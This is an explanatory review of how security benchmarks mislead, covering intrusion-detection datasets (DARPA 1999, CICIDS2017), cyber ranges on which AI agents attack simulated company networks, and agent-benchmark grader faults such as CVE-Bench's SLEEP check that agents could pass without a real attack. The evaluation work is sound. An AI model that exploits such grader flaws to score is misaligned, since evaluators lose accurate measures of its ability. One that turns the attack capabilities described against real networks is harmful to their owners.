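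Other researchers had trouble with background traffic too. McHugh describes a group at IBM's Zurich laboratory that, while building its own test network in 1998, considered modelling users' behaviour, replaying recorded traffic, and running the programs that operating system developers use to test their servers. The group preferred the test programs, but acknowledged that they might distort false alarm results. So the objection to Lincoln Laboratory is that nobody could tell which differences between its test network and a real Air Force base's were harmless, not that it failed to build a perfect copy.

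### Changing one thing at a time

McHugh's standard suggests listing what the real setting contains and the test lacks, then adding one of these elements to the test, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much the score changes. Removing an element from a more realistic test works equally well. If the score barely changes over enough runs, the test can omit that element. A large change means the original score applies only to networks that also lack it.

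Some elements matter only in combination. A security team can do little without monitoring software, which in turn achieves little if nobody acts on its alerts. An evaluator who added each separately might find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that defences don't matter, so it makes sense to test obvious pairs together as well.

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, did something similar before the DARPA evaluations. According to McHugh, they tested a detector called the Network Security Monitor on simple intrusions, first in isolation and then while other programs competed for its computer's processor. Under heavy load, the detector lost 42% of the data it was supposed to monitor, a problem that would not have shown up in a test on an otherwise idle machine.

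*The MAL Simulator* (2026) measured how simulated users affect false alarms in a cyber range. The researchers translated alerts from the range's monitoring software into signs of particular attack steps. With no users or attackers present, the translated alerts wrongly indicated a given attack step 1.7% of the time, because of automated processes such as the mail server. With simulated users running, the figure was 3.3%. Testing without users would have understated the false alarm rate by about half.

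The researchers also trained automated defenders in a simplified simulation of the network. Its noisy version used a false alarm rate of 1%, lower than either figure from the range. With about 260 observable attack steps, a 1% rate produces roughly three false alarms at every time step, while 3.3% would produce eight or nine. A defender trained in this simulation would face more false alarms on the range than it had in training.

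Even that much noise seems to help. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on the same range in 134 attack episodes, with two kinds of attacker and with some machines removed at random. The defender from the noisy simulation got the best overall score of the automated systems. It let the attacker get further in some episodes, but more than made up for this in the score by avoiding unnecessary countermeasures. It chose to wait 94% of the time. The defender from the simulation without noise limited the attacker's damage best but had the highest defence costs. Human operators were better than any of the automated defenders at avoiding false alerts.

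Software can make such comparisons easier. The US Department of Energy describes a tool called Stormbreaker that lets users vary one or more components of an AI test, including the environment, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment.

### What agent environments leave out

Many agent benchmarks are further from a real network than the DARPA simulation was. The things they leave out don't all push an attacker's score in the same direction:

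| On a real network | In a typical agent benchmark | Likely effect on an attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Many machines without a usable flaw | One or a few containers | Too high, because the agent wastes little time on dead ends |
| Staff who investigate and respond | No defenders | Too high |
| Alarms that can end an attack | No penalty for noisy behaviour | Too high |
| Possibly no way in | A guaranteed flaw | Too high, because the agent knows that persistence will pay off |
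| Employees at work | No other users | Unclear, since users make mistakes but also notice odd behaviour |
| Old and forgotten systems | A clean installation | Too low |

These are only expectations, which the procedure above can check. Two results in He and colleagues' survey seem to show large effects, but both look rather different in the original studies. The survey reports that every agent scored zero on tasks with a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests to a website and blocks suspicious ones. It also reports that agents completed under 6% of whole penetration tests, despite an average score of 0.41 on the separate stages.

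### Harmless machines and firewalls

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the firewall result in *PACEbench*. They criticised capture-the-flag tasks for guaranteeing that a flaw exists, which they called a "presumption of guilt". Their benchmark has 17 tasks with a single vulnerable machine each, seven with several machines and an undisclosed number of flaws, five in which the agent must go through one machine to reach the next, and three with a firewall. Seven models had up to five attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

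Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, scoring 0.412 on the single machines, 0.263 on the groups, 0.267 on the chains and 0 behind the firewalls. Several models could exploit one flaw when its machine was alone, but none could when the machine was part of a group. Liu and colleagues attribute this to harmless machines in the group. But the task has their label for groups in which every machine has a flaw, so it isn't clear that harmless machines were the cause.

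The firewall scores are weaker evidence than they look because only three tasks had firewalls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 59% of the single-machine tasks, which had no firewall. At that rate, it would fail all three firewall tasks about one time in five even without the firewalls (0.59³ ≈ 0.2), assuming the tasks were otherwise of average difficulty and independent of each other. Chance is a less likely explanation given that all seven models failed, but models often fail the same tasks. The best check would be to run the same three tasks with the firewalls on and off.

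The tasks were also demanding. Liu and colleagues used the latest stable versions of three widely used firewalls, with no publicly known weaknesses, so an agent had to discover a new way past them. An organisation with an outdated or badly configured firewall would be an easier target. The zeros therefore apply only to 2025 models tested against well-maintained firewalls.

### Completing a whole attack

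The other result comes from *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which divided a penetration test into six stages. Standard tools handled the initial information gathering, and the paper tested nine models on the other five stages using answers written by human experts. The models did worst at choosing the next attack and at writing the code for it, averaging only about 0.25 on each.

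Two fully autonomous agents, PentestAgent and VulnBot, completed 3% and 6% of the end-to-end tests. PentestGPT, an older system that guides the attack step by step, completed 31% in an automated version and 39% when a person carried out its instructions. The low figure in the survey therefore applies only to two particular agents, since a different scaffold did at least five times as well in the same environments. There were 180 end-to-end tests across all the systems, so each percentage is based on fairly few runs.

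Multiplying stage scores doesn't explain the gap. An agent with a 41% chance of passing each of five stages would pass all five only about 1% of the time, but all the systems did better than that. A stage score measures agreement with the experts' answers, and an agent can sometimes succeed by another route or retry after a mistake. Stage scores are useful for finding weak points, but they can't replace a test of the whole attack.

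Both results are out of date as general statements about what AI can do. Yang and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues tested none newer than GPT-5-mini. The evidence on complete attacks is especially clear, because current models can work their way through simulated company networks.

### From small ranges to defended ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges that test whole attacks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of the institute's ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It compares seven models released between August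 2024 and February 2026, and finds that each model's progress depended heavily on how much computation it could use. Each time the computation was multiplied by a given factor, progress rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that fails on a range may therefore only have run out of computation.

The corporate range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In a joint assessment published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while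 the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a deliberately placed route to the goal. CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had initial access. AISI also called its two ranges small and undefended, and said it was working on adding active defences.

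In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender to measure the defender's effect. On an open-source range, the attacker captured every flag on both a 6-machine and a 30-machine network when they were undefended, and none on either against the most effective of three defensive set-ups. On a military-style range, it took control of all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company range, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

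Those are large effects, but the defender both fixed weaknesses in the machines and responded to the attacker in real time. Better settings alone might have stopped some of the same attacks, and a third run with those settings and no defender could have separated the two effects. Picking the best of three defences also makes the drop look larger than it would with an average one. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, so they have an interest in showing that undefended ranges are out of date.

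A defender's competence also matters more than its presence. When a smaller model defended the company range, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model had. But it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same result as with no defender. A benchmark that advertises "active defences" should therefore report how well they work.

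### The Zero Energy range

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports results from AISI's hardest range so far, a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separately managed corporate, management and research systems and automated protection software. The agents started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

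GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Because nobody had planted a route, these results largely answer the objection that agents succeed only when a designer has left them a way in. Luck is also an unlikely explanation on this range, since twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 74% implausible. But repeated runs on one network don't show how often agents would succeed on others.

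They also don't show how the models would do against every kind of defence. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of its individual tasks in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra barely improved on evasion and did not beat Irregular's fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. The word evidently covers quite different levels of protection, so readers need a list of the defences that were running.

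AISI provides such a list, along with the range's other limits. According to Zorz, the protection software ran automatically, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they worked badly on the simulated machines. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the models' safeguards against misuse were off. All of these conditions could make the attack easier than one carried out with the public versions of the models against a well-run company.

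Other differences are harder to interpret. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that most organisations accumulate. AISI noted that a network without cloud services is unusual today. Cloud-based security tools might have caught the agents, while a forgotten old server might have given them an easier way in. AISI also said a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance could have improved the agents' results.

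AISI also disclosed that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines meant to block access. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on the range, so the mistake alone did not make the task easy. But it could have made the difference between success and failure for the two newer models in some runs. Repeating the 12 runs with the correct router settings would show how much it helped.

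## Checking the labels and the grading

Realistic attacks on a realistic network still give a misleading score if the labels are wrong or the grader is faulty. Both problems cause failures to count as successes and successes to count as failures.

### When a probe counts as an attack

Lincoln Laboratory's labels depended on the attacker's intent, which the laboratory knew because its own team had launched every attack. McHugh objected that a detector has only the traffic to go on, and traffic often doesn't reveal intent. Computers routinely probe one another to find out whether a service is available, and a scan for weak points can look the same. Hostile intent is a reasonable guess if a machine answers a probe and the sender never follows up, but if the machine doesn't answer, the detector can't infer the sender's intent.

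Stealthy attacks made this worse, because an evaluator can slow a scan down until it resembles ordinary background traffic and still label it an attack. A detector that ignores the scan is marked as having missed an attack, even though one that flagged all such traffic would raise constant false alarms on a real network.

McHugh suggested that the evaluator and the contestants could agree on a threshold. If they define an attack as more than ten probes a minute from one sender, a detector that ignores slower probing has made no mistake, whatever the sender intended. McHugh found no sign that Lincoln Laboratory and the contestants had agreed on their definitions.

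### Credit for lucky alarms

Even correct labels don't help if the rule for matching alarms to attacks is too loose. The 1999 evaluation counted any alarm that identified the right machine within 60 seconds of an attack as a detection. Mahoney and Chan applied this rule to SPADE, an anomaly detector that examines only TCP SYN packets, which open a connection. In one setting, SPADE got credit for detecting six attacks while raising 200 false alarms. Five of those attacks sent no SYN packets, so SPADE had nothing to detect. Mahoney and Chan concluded these detections were probably coincidences. Four of the five attacks had several targets, and an alarm for any one target counted as a detection.

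As a rough calculation, suppose a program raises 200 alarms at random times during the 197 hours of test traffic, spread evenly over the four main victim machines. A five-minute attack on one of those machines has a seven-minute window once the leeway is included. The chance that one of the machine's 50 alarms falls in that window is about 50 × 7/11,820, or 3%. At that rate, the program would by chance be credited with detecting about five of the 177 attacks in Mahoney and Chan's test.

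SPADE's default setting got credit for eight attacks, which is not much better than luck, and another setting detected only one. The number expected by luck depends on how long the attacks last and how the alarms cluster. A researcher can estimate it by shifting all of a detector's alarms by several hours and scoring them again. Any attacks the detector still gets credit for were probably detected by luck.

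### How CICIDS2017 divided traffic into records

Later datasets also had labelling problems. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* describes most of eleven earlier datasets as out of date and unreliable. The institute built CIC-IDS2017 to replace them, recording five days of simulated office activity and attacks in July 2017. The dataset became one of the most widely used in the field. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw traffic and checked how the institute had turned it into labelled records (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*).

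Each of the 2.8 million records describes a flow, which is the set of packets that pass in either direction between two addresses, using the same ports and protocol, within a certain time. The institute's software, CICFlowMeter, closed a flow after 120 seconds or at the first FIN packet, which a computer sends when it has finished transmitting. A TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a FIN, so the software recorded the last few packets of the connection as a separate flow.

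These leftover flows usually contained just two packets and carried no attack, but they generally had the same label as the connection they came from. They made up 25.9% of the dataset. The software also ignored RST packets, which break off a connection immediately, so it could merge two unrelated connections into one flow.

### What the CICIDS2017 labels got wrong

The institute labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker and a victim during the attack period, without checking what the flow contained. Engelen and colleagues found that many flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet attack, for example, infected machines tried to contact their controller, but it rejected about two in three connections. In some denial-of-service attacks, later connections failed because the server had crashed.

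Engelen and colleagues relabelled these flows as "attempted" attacks and counted them as harmless when testing classifiers. They argued that a detector examining each flow separately can't determine whether an empty connection belongs to an attack. This is McHugh's question again, and the answer depends on what the detector is for. A company would probably want an alarm when an infected machine tries to reach its controller, even if the connection fails.

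A different problem affected DoS Hulk, which accounted for about 41% of the original attack records. The attack works by making a web server hold connections open, but the institute used an outdated tool that signaled the server to close them. Engelen and colleagues concluded that this made the attack ineffective.

In total, they reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the original records. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected data. The table gives its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall:

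| Attack | Original records | Corrected records | Original F1 | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would have seen no problem.

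Moving confusing cases out of the attack category makes the task easier, so the higher scores don't prove that the new labels are right. Inspecting the traffic gives stronger evidence for the labels. The cross-site scripting result is based on only about seven test records.

### Errors that survived the repair

Rosay, Cheval and colleagues soon found more errors. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, they reported that 34 of the 84 features in the published files were miscalculated, and that some flows from an attacker's address were labelled "benign" though they looked just like a port scan. One of the dataset's creators told them to trust the labels over the institute's website where the two disagreed. But the labelling software was proprietary, so they couldn't confirm that these flows were mislabelled.

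Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, also reported attacks without correct labels, along with duplicated and misordered packets. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reconstructed the labelling rules, corrected them and published them for the first time. They also found errors in the institute's 2018 successor dataset and recommended publishing the labelling rules with every new dataset.

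Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, compared five versions of CICIDS2017. Lanvin and colleagues' version labelled 64,185 of Thursday's flows as port scans, while the original dataset and Engelen and colleagues' repaired version labelled none. On Engelen and colleagues' version, a detector that recognised the whole scan would have appeared to raise about 64,000 false alarms, on nearly 18% of the flows labelled harmless that day.

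Researchers also disagree about where a flow should end. Engelen and colleagues followed the TCP standard, but Pekar and Jozsa point out that commercial tools usually close a flow at the first FIN or RST. Records that follow the standard may therefore differ from what a detector receives in practice. The repaired software had a new fault that left more than 100 FIN or RST packets in some flows.

Pekar and Jozsa's random forest scored highly on all five versions, and they warn that good results can hide bad data. Researchers still use the dataset. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, started with a corrected version but still had to remove 384,774 flows that were duplicates or had conflicting labels. Four detectors then caught at least 99.9% of known attacks, a result Zaro calls a ceiling rather than an estimate of performance in the field.

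### Four kinds of agent grader

An agent can reach its goal in many ways, so a benchmark can't simply compare its actions with a list of correct ones. The grader looks for evidence of success instead, and each kind of evidence can mislead. The table covers honest errors, leaving aside agents that deliberately manipulate the grader:

| What the grader checks | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|
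| A flag | The agent guesses the flag or comes across a stray copy | The agent finds the flag but submits it in an unexpected format |
| A program crash | The agent's file triggers a different flaw | The file triggers the right flaw, but the grader attributes the crash to another one |
| A changed system state | The agent causes the change without carrying out the attack | The attack works in a way that the grader doesn't look for |
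| A written report, judged by a model | The report convincingly describes a flaw that doesn't exist | The report describes a real flaw that is missing from the reference answer |

Flags are the simplest to grade. If the flag is a long random string that exists only on the target machine, an agent is very unlikely to guess it. But a correct flag doesn't show whether the agent used the intended flaw or an easier one that the task's designer overlooked.

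CyberGym's test requires a crash in the old version of the program and no crash in the repaired one. This is much stricter than the DARPA matching rule because it links the crash to the code the developers changed.

That link can fail in both directions. If the developers fixed two flaws at once, a file that triggers the wrong one will still crash only the old version. The same can happen if the repair makes the program reject a whole class of unusual files. A file might also trigger the right flaw in the old version but crash the repaired version because of a second, unrelated flaw, which CyberGym would count as a failure. An agent would also get no credit for finding a previously unknown flaw still present in the repaired version, although that might be more useful to the developers than the expected answer.

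Written reports are harder to grade because the judge often has no direct evidence that the flaw exists. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking for something a program can test, such as a working attack or a repair. *CWE-bench* (2026), which asks agents to find and repair flaws in real software, uses panels of models and human reviewers to improve the tests rather than to grade reports. The reviewers adjust each test to check how the repaired program behaves, so that the test rejects incomplete repairs and memorised fixes.

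### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled a checklist for finding such faults. It rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part of the checklist covers how the benchmark's developers report results:

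| Part | Examples of checks |
|---|---|
| Task validity | State tool versions; keep services running; clear leftovers from earlier tasks; keep answers away from the agent; freeze the environment; verify the answers; write a program that solves each task; investigate odd results in trial runs |
| Outcome validity: text answers | Accept equivalent wordings; prevent success by guessing or by listing every possible answer |
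| Outcome validity: code | Check the quality of the tests; cover unusual cases; make sure that results are repeatable |
| Outcome validity: system state | Include every state that a successful agent could produce; notice unrelated changes; make sure that a trivial change can't pass |
| Outcome validity: model judges | Measure accuracy, consistency and agreement with people |
| Reporting | Publish data and code; disclose known flaws and their effects; report statistical significance and baselines |

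Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, of which only Cybench was about security. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Their review covered benchmarks in use between January 2024 and March 2025, so later versions may have fixed some of these faults.

The clearest failure was in τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The agent is supposed to refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time.

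WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, had a similar fault. Its model judge accepted an empty reply as correct when the right answer was "N/A". This and another grading fault raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points.

### How CVE-Bench overstated success

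Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped to build. In this benchmark, agents try to exploit known flaws in web applications, and the software checks whether they have achieved one of several results, such as gaining access to a database. The researchers found two serious faults in the benchmark.

One grading flaw involved time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a website's database query. The attacker can't see the data directly, so the query tells the database to pause if a guess is correct, and a slow response confirms the guess. The grader checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. But the word could appear in the log without the database ever executing the command, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. This overstated success by 32.5 percentage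 points.

The other fault was in the grading of attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server. The agent was on the same internal network, so it could pass by contacting the server itself, without attacking the application. Zhu and colleagues noticed the fault because agents consistently passed this check in trial runs. When they blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10 percentage points.

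The 32.5-point error can't apply to the first published CVE-Bench results, because the best of those was 12.5%, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). Zhu and colleagues describe the revision as part of the benchmark's development, so the figures show how large these graders' errors could be, not how much to subtract from any CVE-Bench score.

The version of a benchmark matters for the same reason. *CyberEvolver* notes that CVE-Bench 2.0 included the corrections and that version 2.1.0 tightened another success condition. In February 2026, seven months after Zhu and colleagues published the faults, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported a score of 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. The faulty graders may have inflated that score, but we can't tell by how much from the score alone.

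### Testing the grader before using its scores

An evaluator can find many of these faults by running an agent that does nothing. This agent should fail every task that requires an action. The evaluator should separately report tasks whose correct response is to refuse or leave the system alone, because passing them is weak evidence of skill. The evaluator can also run an agent that submits random answers and one that prints every file it can read.

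The next step is to run a known-correct solution to every task several times. If any run fails, the task may be broken or the grader too strict. If a task can be solved in several ways, it helps to test more than one, since the grader may accept only the method its designer had in mind.

These two tests wouldn't have caught the SLEEP fault. An idle agent never sends a database query, and a correct attack actually makes the database pause. The evaluator also needs attempts that look right but fail, such as a query that contains the word SLEEP without executing it.

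Finally, a security expert should check a random sample of passes and another of failures, preferably without knowing the grades. If *s* is the reported score, *a* the share of passes that were wrongly graded and *b* the share of failures that were wrongly graded, the true success rate is *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. For example, if an agent scores 80% and the expert finds that 3 of 30 passes and 6 of 30 failures were wrongly graded, the corrected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%.

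Even if all 30 sampled passes are correct, up to about 10% of all passes could plausibly be wrong. The expert should also sample each type of task separately, because a fault may affect only a rare type. A random sample of 1,000 records from CICIDS2017 would contain, on average, fewer than one botnet record.

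## Testing whether irrelevant clues can produce a high score

A detector can score well by relying on irrelevant clues. If every attack in a dataset comes from the same computer, a program can score perfectly just by recognising that computer. The Android classifier that partly learned to tell app stores apart used a similar shortcut. One way to look for shortcuts is to build a program too simple to have the ability being tested and see how well it scores.

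### A detector that should not work

Mahoney and Chan tested this with the 1999 DARPA data. They had developed several anomaly detectors that did well on it, but some of the detections made little sense. So they wrote SAD (Simple Anomaly Detector), which they thought could not work on a real network.

SAD examines only one byte of each packet that opens a TCP connection to a machine inside the simulated base, and ignores all other packets. During training, it records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur. During testing, it raises an alarm when the byte has a value that never occurred in training, unless another such packet arrived within the past minute.

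To choose the byte, Mahoney and Chan trained versions of SAD on week 1 and tested them on the labelled attacks in week 2. They kept the versions that detected at least one attack for every ten false alarms, retrained them on week 3 and tested them on weeks 4 and 5, where the traffic they used contained evidence of 177 attacks. They then repeated the test after mixing in real traffic. Some of the results were:

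| Byte examined | Attacks detected, simulated traffic | False alarms | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

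Using only the third byte of the sender's address, SAD detected 45% of the attacks and stayed well below the 1999 limit of 100 false alarms. A program that reads one byte should have done much worse than the four best systems of 1999, but its detection rate was roughly the same as theirs. The comparison is inexact because the evaluators had not scored those systems on every attack.

### Why one byte was enough

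In the attack-free weeks, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so an attack from any other address was likely to stand out. Mahoney and Chan compared this with traffic to the main server of a university computer science department, which received connections from 24,924 addresses. About 45% of those addresses connected only once, and 53% first appeared in the second half of the recording.

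New addresses were common on the real server. Yet many of the attacks SAD caught in the simulation targeted public web and mail servers, where connections from unfamiliar addresses are normal.

The time-to-live value could also distinguish attacks from background traffic. Every router lowers this counter by one so that looping packets eventually expire. Many attack packets had a value one lower than background packets did. Mahoney and Chan thought this was because Lincoln Laboratory had generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same sender address. Seven unrelated attacks had values of 253 or 126, which never appeared in the training traffic.

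The simulated traffic was also too uniform. Its web requests named only five browsers, while real requests named 807 browsers and other programs and included some misspelled keywords. In the simulation, only two kinds of attack skipped the customary greeting at the start of a mail session. About 3% of real mail sessions skipped it too, so a rule based on the greeting would raise false alarms on a real network. An attacker could also evade the rule by adding the greeting, because neither attack depends on leaving it out.

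### Mixing in real traffic

To find out how much these artifacts mattered, Mahoney and Chan added an hour of university traffic to each hour of simulated traffic, shifting the timestamps so that both seemed to happen at once. They left the simulated traffic in place. If an attribute takes *r<sub>S</sub>* different values in the simulation and *r<sub>R</sub>* in real traffic, the number in the mixture, *r<sub>M</sub>*, must satisfy

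max(*r<sub>S</sub>*, *r<sub>R</sub>*) ≤ *r<sub>M</sub>* ≤ *r<sub>S</sub>* + *r<sub>R</sub>*.

For the source addresses above, that gives between 24,924 and 24,953, so the simulation adds almost nothing.

On the mixed traffic, the third-byte version of SAD lost its misleading clue and raised no alarms, presumably because every possible value now appeared in training. The first-byte version still detected four attacks, all neptune floods. Neptune forges sender addresses from unassigned ranges, so an odd address is a real sign of this attack.

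Mahoney and Chan then tested five serious anomaly detectors, including four of their own, and judged whether each detection had a legitimate basis. For example, they accepted an unusual sender address as a reason to flag password guessing on a login service, but not as a reason to flag an attack on a public website. They allowed each detector up to 100 false alarms, except SPADE, which they allowed 200 and ran in a mode that uses the sender's address.

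| Detector | Detections, simulated traffic | Share judged legitimate | Detections, mixed traffic | Share judged legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 33% | 1 | 100% |
| PHAD | 51 | 61% | 23 | 83% |
| ALAD | 47 | 34% | 12 | 83% |
| LERAD | 87 | 56% | 30 | 83% |
| NETAD | 128 | 48% | 41 | 67% |

LERAD, which learns rules about normal connections, detected 26 attacks mainly by the sender's address. After real traffic was mixed in, it detected none that way. Its questionable detections fell from 38 to 5, but its legitimate ones also fell, from 49 to 25, so artifacts explain only part of the drop. Real traffic contains more unusual but harmless activity, which uses up the allowed false alarms and hides some attacks.

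The old data greatly exaggerated how many attacks each of the five detectors would catch, but their ranking did not change. That is weak support for using the old data to compare detectors, since another group of detectors might have relied on the artifacts less evenly.

The experiment used only one source of real traffic, recorded two to three years after the simulation, so some of the extra variety could reflect newer software or network use at one university. Mahoney and Chan described their rules for deciding which detections were legitimate as somewhat subjective. The real traffic also contained some attacks, which could have lowered the detection counts by training the detectors to treat similar attacks as normal.

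Mixing in real traffic also can't remove a clue if that traffic adds little variety to the field containing it. All the real traffic went to a single server, so it added only one destination address, and every questionable detection LERAD still made depended on the destination address. Mahoney and Chan did not test the logs recorded on the victim machines, which came from real software and may not have had the same problem. They also expected the artifacts to matter less for signature-based detectors.

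### The same clues in later datasets

Nearly two decades later, the time-to-live value could still be used to identify attacks. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) studied nPrintML, a classifier that scored almost perfectly on CICIDS2017. To see how it made its decisions, they used their tool Trustee, which builds a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) that imitates a more complicated model.

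The tree split traffic mainly on individual bits of the time-to-live value. In CICIDS2017, the harmless traffic came from inside the test network and the attacks came from outside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine whose packets started with a value of 64, while one flooding attack came from a Windows machine that started at 128. The classifier could therefore separate much of the traffic by its origin.

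*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven widely used intrusion datasets and found questionable design choices in all of them. In UNSW-NB15, the network protocol and time-to-live values alone separated attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey of more recent work, notes that most benchmarks still use synthetic or test-network traffic.

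Flood and colleagues also compared a neural network called LUCID with a much simpler method on the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017. LUCID uses 100 numbers per flow, while the simpler method used only the total TCP size, the total packet size and the duration. Both had an accuracy of 0.997. All the denial-of-service attacks had targeted the same default web page, so in 97% of cases the server's replies added up to within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never appeared in the harmless traffic. LUCID might still be better on more varied traffic, but we can't tell from this dataset.

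To find such clues automatically, Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on one feature at a time for each type of attack and recorded the best F1 score. This is a more general version of the SAD test. A feature can score high because it is a real sign of an attack, as a surge in traffic can be for a flooding attack, so a high score doesn't prove that the feature is an artifact. Someone who understands the attack has to decide whether the feature would mean the same thing on a real network.

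### When removing a clue changes nothing

If a classifier still scores well without a suspected clue, it may have real ability, or it may have found another shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues showed how easily a classifier can find another shortcut. They repeatedly removed influential features, including the time-to-live bits, from nPrintML's data and retrained the classifier each time. When only bits from the optional part of the TCP header remained, it still achieved an F1 score of 0.990.

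They found something similar with a neural network that distinguished traffic sent over a VPN, an encrypted connection, from other traffic. The network read 784 bytes per sample, but a decision tree using three of them reproduced all its decisions on the test data. The recordings of ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, which about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked. Byte 49 therefore held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in samples with the header, neither of which is related to encryption.

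Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic, and the F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network had many other shortcuts. Altering a sixth of the input could also have destroyed useful information, so the final drop may not be due to shortcuts alone.

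Testing a classifier on new examples can be more convincing. In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a short message with an overstated length, and a vulnerable server fills out its reply with private data from its memory. A random forest trained on CICIDS2017 detected every Heartbleed sample in its test set, though there were only about three. In the dataset, the attacker had left the connection open between messages. When Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each successful theft, the classifier missed all of them.

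They also tested nPrintML on traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 score was 0.282 and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. This is good evidence that the classifier didn't transfer to that network, but it doesn't show why, because the network, the attacks and the source of the labels had all changed at once.

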